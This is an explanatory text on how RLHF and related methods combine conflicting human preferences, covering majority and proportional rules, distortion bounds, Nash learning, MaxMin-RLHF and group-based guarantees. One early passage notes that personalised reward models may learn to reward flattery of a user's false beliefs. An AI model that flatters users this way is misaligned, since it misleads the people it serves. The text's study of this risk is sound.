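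Halpern and colleagues propose small ensembles of reward functions as a compromise, because each function represents tastes that many people share. This prevents a chatbot from adapting to every belief of one person, but it could still give each political camp a chatbot that agrees with it. For highly contested or sensitive questions, they suggest a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's views.

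Developers could also limit personalisation to matters such as length, tone and format. This is hard because a choice between two responses doesn't show whether the user preferred the style or the opinion. The benchmarks for personal reward models give full credit for correctly predicting a user's preference for flattery, so a high score doesn't show that a model avoids rewarding it. A direct test would use questions with known answers and check whether, when a user already believes a false answer, personal reward models favour it more often than a shared reward model does.

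## Choosing a rule for combining preferences

A chatbot often has to give one answer to someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Suppose 60% of users always prefer the river metaphor, 40% always prefer the weaver metaphor, and each user is satisfied only by their favourite.

| Policy | River fans satisfied | Weaver fans satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the river | 100% | 0% | 60% |
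| River 60% of the time, weaver 40% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Each half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Each user's favourite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When a model gives a single answer, choosing between two options in proportion to their votes satisfies fewer people on average than always choosing the majority's option. If the majority's share is p, the share of people satisfied falls by (2p − 1)(1 − p). That is about 1 percentage point when p is 51%, 8 points when p is 60%, and at most 12.5 points, when p is 75%.

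The main argument for proportional answers is that people use a model repeatedly. Someone who prefers the weaver metaphor and asks for ten metaphors never gets a weaver under majority rule, but has a 99.4% chance of at least one under the proportional policy. If users can ask again when they dislike an answer, the proportional policy satisfies 76% of them within two attempts and 87.5% within three, while majority rule stays at 60%. The proportional policy also lets people discover tastes they share with a minority, and it keeps the kind of answer the minority prefers in the text that people rate for later training.

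Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that majority rule is unstable near a tie. If 51% of a population prefers one of two answers, a random panel of 101 raters will still favour the other 42% of the time, and the chatbot will then switch completely to that answer.

Users benefit mostly from variety, though, rather than from exact proportions. A chatbot that gives the river first and the weaver on request satisfies 60% of users on the first attempt and everyone by the second.

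### How much benefit comparisons can hide

Counting satisfied users treats everyone's gain as equal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead ask how much average benefit a training method can lose because it sees only comparisons. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and the chance that a user prefers A to B is

σ(b × (u(A) − u(B)))

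The number b measures how reliably people follow their own utilities. Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the KL weight of the same name. If b is 5, a user who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99.3% of the time, and a user whose utilities for the two responses differ by 0.1 picks the one they value more 62% of the time.

A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the benefit available to them.

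Gölz and colleagues describe the scores that RLHF fits as the utilities of a "mythical user", a single imaginary person whose preferences would best explain everybody's votes. A policy that suits this person may not suit real users.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose about 20% of users value one special metaphor at 1 and the many others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special one at 0 and the others at 0.1. If b is 5, every pair of metaphors splits the vote 50–50, because the 20% vote for the special one almost every time, and the 80% prefer the others so slightly that they often vote for it too. The special metaphor's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But a method that gets one anonymous vote from each user cannot identify the special metaphor and will usually select a different one.

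Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

The bound is 1.08 when b is 1, 2.53 when b is 5 and 5.00 when b is 10. It rises with b because people who nearly always pick their favourite reveal less about how much they prefer it. With several comparisons per user, a method could in principle detect that the same people keep choosing the special metaphor, but the bound still holds for RLHF.

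### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback uses the vote shares directly instead of converting them into one score per response. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat more than half the time when both answer a prompt and a random user picks the better answer. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The allowed policies are those within a chosen KL divergence of the starting model.

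In the earlier example with daring, plain and dull metaphors, Nash learning always chooses the daring one if every policy is allowed, because most raters prefer it to each of the others. Bradley-Terry fitting ranks the metaphors by Borda count, which puts the plain one first, although its average utility is less than half that of the daring one. When majority preferences form a cycle, as with the river, the weaver and the thief, Nash learning chooses each metaphor a third of the time.

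Nash learning's distortion exactly matches the lower bound, and the proof is short. Let N be the average utility of the Nash policy and M that of the best allowed policy. When b is 5, Gölz and colleagues show that the Nash policy's win rate against the best policy exceeds one half by at most

1.25N − 0.493M

The 1.25 is the slope of the choice curve at its steepest point. The 0.493 is the slope of a straight line from the curve's midpoint to its value at a utility difference of 1. Since no allowed policy beats the Nash policy more than half the time, this expression can't be negative. M is therefore at most 2.53 (1.25/0.493) times N.

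None of this helps users who prefer the weaver metaphor. Kim and colleagues point out that Nash learning without a KL limit always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority is only slightly above 50%. If each user values their favourite metaphor at 1 and the other at 0, always giving the river metaphor, which the majority prefers, produces the highest possible average benefit, so its distortion is 1. Distortion measures only the loss in average benefit and doesn't account for how fairly a policy shares benefit among users.

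### When RLHF does much worse

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the lower bound, or 6.4 when b is 5. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with b. The following example, adapted from Gölz and colleagues, gives users' utilities for three responses.

| Share of users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With b at 5, A wins 3.2% of its comparisons with C, and B wins 3.6%. If nearly all the data on A and B comes from comparisons with C, the reward model scores B above A. Suppose the starting model almost never gives C and the KL limit keeps it that way. That leaves A and B, and RLHF trains the policy to give B, even though A has an average utility of 0.19 to B's 0.03 and would win 71% of direct comparisons with B. In a similar example with b at 10 and a minority of only 0.02%, A is 500 times as good as B.

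In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) trace this failure to a mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the starting model gives. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer caps extreme scores before training the policy. When the compared responses come from the starting model, the distortion grows only in proportion to b, as it does for Nash learning, though the constant may be larger. When there is a mismatch, the distortion also grows, over a representative range of KL penalties, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the largest ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the starting model's output. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by collecting comparisons of the starting model's responses.

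That remedy may be easier than switching to Nash learning, whose guarantee in the example above depends on knowing what share of raters prefer A to B. A dataset where nearly every comparison involves C has the least data on that pair.

Worst-case ratios also poorly predict how methods perform on typical populations. Kim and colleagues compared the methods on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choices beat a randomly selected film in 77.8% of comparisons, and Nash learning's in 77.1%. A ratio depends, too, on what counts as zero. In the example of the special metaphor, the averages of 0.20 and 0.08 differ by a factor of 2.5. If every competent metaphor gave each user one more unit of benefit, the votes would stay the same, but the averages would be 1.20 and 1.08, a ratio of 1.11.

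### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average reward with the reward of the worst-off group. The developer first chooses the number of groups. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best fits that rater's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to increase that reward, with the usual KL penalty.

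The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups with opposing tastes. As the majority grew from the same size as the minority to ten times its size, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70.4% to 42.0%. The next table shows how often each trained policy beat the starting model when GPT-4 judged by the minority's tastes.

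| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the max-min policy on equal groups, so the second row is the fairer comparison. The gains over it are 8, 2 and 3 points, but each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points because there were only 50 test prompts. The larger gap from the bottom row is partly due to the different mix of raters.

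Max-min ignores the size of a group. If each metaphor is worth 1 to users who prefer it and 0 to everyone else, the rule uses each metaphor half the time, even when only 1% of users want the weaver. It then satisfies 50% of users on average, whereas always using the river would satisfy 99%. Splitting the raters into more groups also gives small or unusual clusters more power over the result.

Raters' comparisons determine only the gaps between a group's scores, so they give no basis for comparing score levels between groups. Suppose river fans' reward model scores the river 2 and the weaver 0, and weaver fans' model does the reverse. Max-min then uses each metaphor half the time. Adding 1 to both of the weaver fans' scores, so that the weaver gets 3 and the river 1, leaves the predicted votes unchanged. But weaver fans now look better off, so max-min uses the river 75% of the time. Shirali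 and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards avoids this dependence on arbitrary zero points. A developer using max-min has to choose a common zero, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model, and that choice affects whom the policy favours.

### Answering in proportion to first choices

Kim and colleagues aim to give each response a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Their method needs no group labels. Everyone who ranks a response first votes for it against every other response, so the share who rank it first can't exceed its lowest vote share in those comparisons. The method sets each response's probability by dividing this upper limit by the sum of the limits for all responses.

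For the river and the weaver, the limits are 60% and 40%, so the policy matches the vote exactly. It also closely matches the vote for the three earlier metaphors.

| Metaphor | Lowest vote share | Probability under the rule | True share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daring | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Plain | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| Dull | 10% | 9% | 10% |

An exact match is impossible in general because populations with different first choices can produce the same pairwise votes. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some fixed fraction of its share and always give a response that beats all others by majority vote.

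Proportionality lowers win rates. In the film test, the proportional policy beat a random film in 59.9% of comparisons, about 18 percentage points less than RLHF. But every film got at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance. A 3-billion-parameter language model trained on simulated votes about ten colours did much worse. Its win rate against the starting model was 61.6%, compared with 85.7% for direct preference optimisation, yet one colour got less than 9% of its proportional share. A separate setting lets developers trade proportionality for a higher win rate.

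The rule limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with 40% of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above 70%, whatever preferences it reports. With the film rankings, when one group voted strategically, its favourite's probability rose by an average of 6.1 points under RLHF, 1.2 points under Nash learning and less than 0.1 points under a version of Kim and colleagues' rule.

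Nobody has to name the groups, but whoever draws up the list of responses still influences how much probability each group's preferred responses get. Suppose the list contains ten river metaphors that people like about equally, plus one weaver metaphor. Each river's lowest vote share is 50%, against another river, and the weaver's is 40%. The rule gives the rivers 93% of the probability in total and the weaver 7%, although 40% of people rank the weaver first. To avoid this, a developer would first have to group different wordings of the same idea, as with preference matching.

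### Guarantees for named groups

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. They aim to ensure that members of every group would not, on average, clearly prefer any fixed mix of responses to what they receive. Each group then gets the same distortion bound that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population, measured against the group's own best fixed mix.

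Groups can overlap, so a developer can't simply run Nash learning on each one. A user may be over 50, a coffee expert and a parent, but can receive only one answer. The algorithm keeps a mix of responses for each group and combines the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to. After each comparison, it updates the mixes and their weights. One comparison per user is enough, but a group one-tenth the size of another needs about ten times as many users in the whole dataset for the same accuracy.

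The benefit depends on how well group membership predicts taste. Suppose 60% of users belong to a group in which 80% prefer the river, and the other 40% belong to a group in which 70% prefer the weaver. Users overall still prefer the river 60–40, but giving each group its majority's favourite satisfies 76% of them. If membership were unrelated to taste, the figure would remain at 60%.

In a test on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the algorithm, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Choosing coffees at random scored 1.12, so most of the gain came from avoiding the harm that a population-wide policy did to some groups. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice. This second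 result shows that the algorithm works on a language task, but simulated personas may differ in more clear-cut ways than people do.

Brodkey and colleagues' method requires developers to name the groups before training and to know each user's memberships afterwards. That raises the same concerns about privacy and stereotypes as other uses of demographics. The method also gives no special protection to people whose tastes are unusual within their own group. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) describes how to avoid naming groups by learning a set of policies that make different trade-offs between conflicting preferences, but someone then has to decide which policy each user gets.

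### The case for one averaged score

The alternatives all give extra power to whoever chooses the number of clusters, lists the responses or names the groups. An average with equal weights requires none of these decisions. The chatbot also doesn't need to know who is asking, and developers have only one policy to test for dangerous behaviour.

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy may be better than personalised ones when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, two users who ask the same medical question should get the same facts even if they belong to different groups.

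An average also limits how much a small, extreme group can get. Suppose 2% of raters want a chatbot to help with serious crimes. Under a proportional rule, the chatbot would help with 2% of such requests. Max-min could give this group as much weight as everyone else combined. If utilities run from 0 to 1, as in Gölz and colleagues' model, the group can add at most 0.02 to a response's average. Without limits on utilities, a few people with very intense preferences could still dominate the average.

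The main weakness of this defence is that ordinary reward models rank responses by Borda count, not by average utility, which can't be determined from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show that linking pairs of comparisons by the same person allows a partial correction, because the links help to estimate how much preferences vary.

Even if every type of user gives feedback on every pair, an exact method that trains the policy directly can learn only from pairs on which all the types agree and must discard the rest. To use all the data and still find the right average, a developer would have to train a reward model for each type and average their scores, which loses much of the simplicity of a single score.

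### A fact, a refusal and a poem

For factual questions, a developer should hold responses to a shared standard of truth by checking them against evidence, and use preferences only to choose among the correct ones. For example, 0.999…, with the 9s repeating forever, equals 1, but suppose 40% of raters prefer an explanation that it is slightly less. A proportional policy would be wrong 40% of the time and max-min perhaps half the time, so a single standard is clearly better. But a standard derived from preferences could still be wrong. If 60% of raters preferred the wrong explanation, majority rule and Nash learning would give it every time, and an average could favour it too. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as a tool for questions without a right answer, such as which poem is better.

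A refusal policy also needs to be consistent. Suppose 40% of raters think a chatbot should explain how to pick a common door lock, so it answers 40% of the time. Anyone who asks five times then has a 92% chance of getting the instructions, while someone with a good reason who asks once will probably be refused. One rule for everyone is better, but averaging raters' preferences is a doubtful way to choose it because the people who might be burgled are not among the raters. Developers can instead write explicit principles, as in Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of them. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list also comes from combining people's views. Its advantage is that the public can read it and object.

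The argument for a single standard is weak for poems. A reader who gets the wrong kind of poem loses little and can ask for another, and readers don't all need the same one. A shared standard can still exclude plagiarism or a poem on the wrong subject. Among good poems, offering variety serves people better than always choosing one winner, and matching a user's known taste is better still.

### Giving several answers or asking

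A chatbot can sometimes avoid the choice by giving both metaphors. Suppose a user's favourite is worth 1 and the effort of reading two metaphors subtracts 0.1. Giving both then has an average utility of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for always giving the river. Giving both is better if the amount subtracted is smaller than the minority's share, so at a 95–5 split it would have to be below 0.05. The same rule applies to asking the user which kind they want, except that the amount subtracted is for the extra exchange.

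These options have limits. An agent that sends an email on a user's behalf can send only one version, and a chatbot can't both refuse a request and fulfil it. Presenting two sides of a settled factual question misleads people about the evidence. But when informed people disagree about values, an answer that explains the main positions can be more useful than one that takes a side.

Comparisons may also undervalue such answers. River fans slightly prefer the river alone to the pair (1 compared with 0.9), while weaver fans much prefer the pair (0.9 compared with 0). If everyone always votes for their favourite, the river alone wins 60–40, and both majority rule and Nash learning reject the pair, despite its higher average. If people choose as in Gölz and colleagues' model with b at 5, river fans often vote for the pair because they barely mind it, and the pair wins with 62% of the vote. A developer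 could avoid depending on raters to vote inconsistently by also asking how satisfied they would be with each answer.
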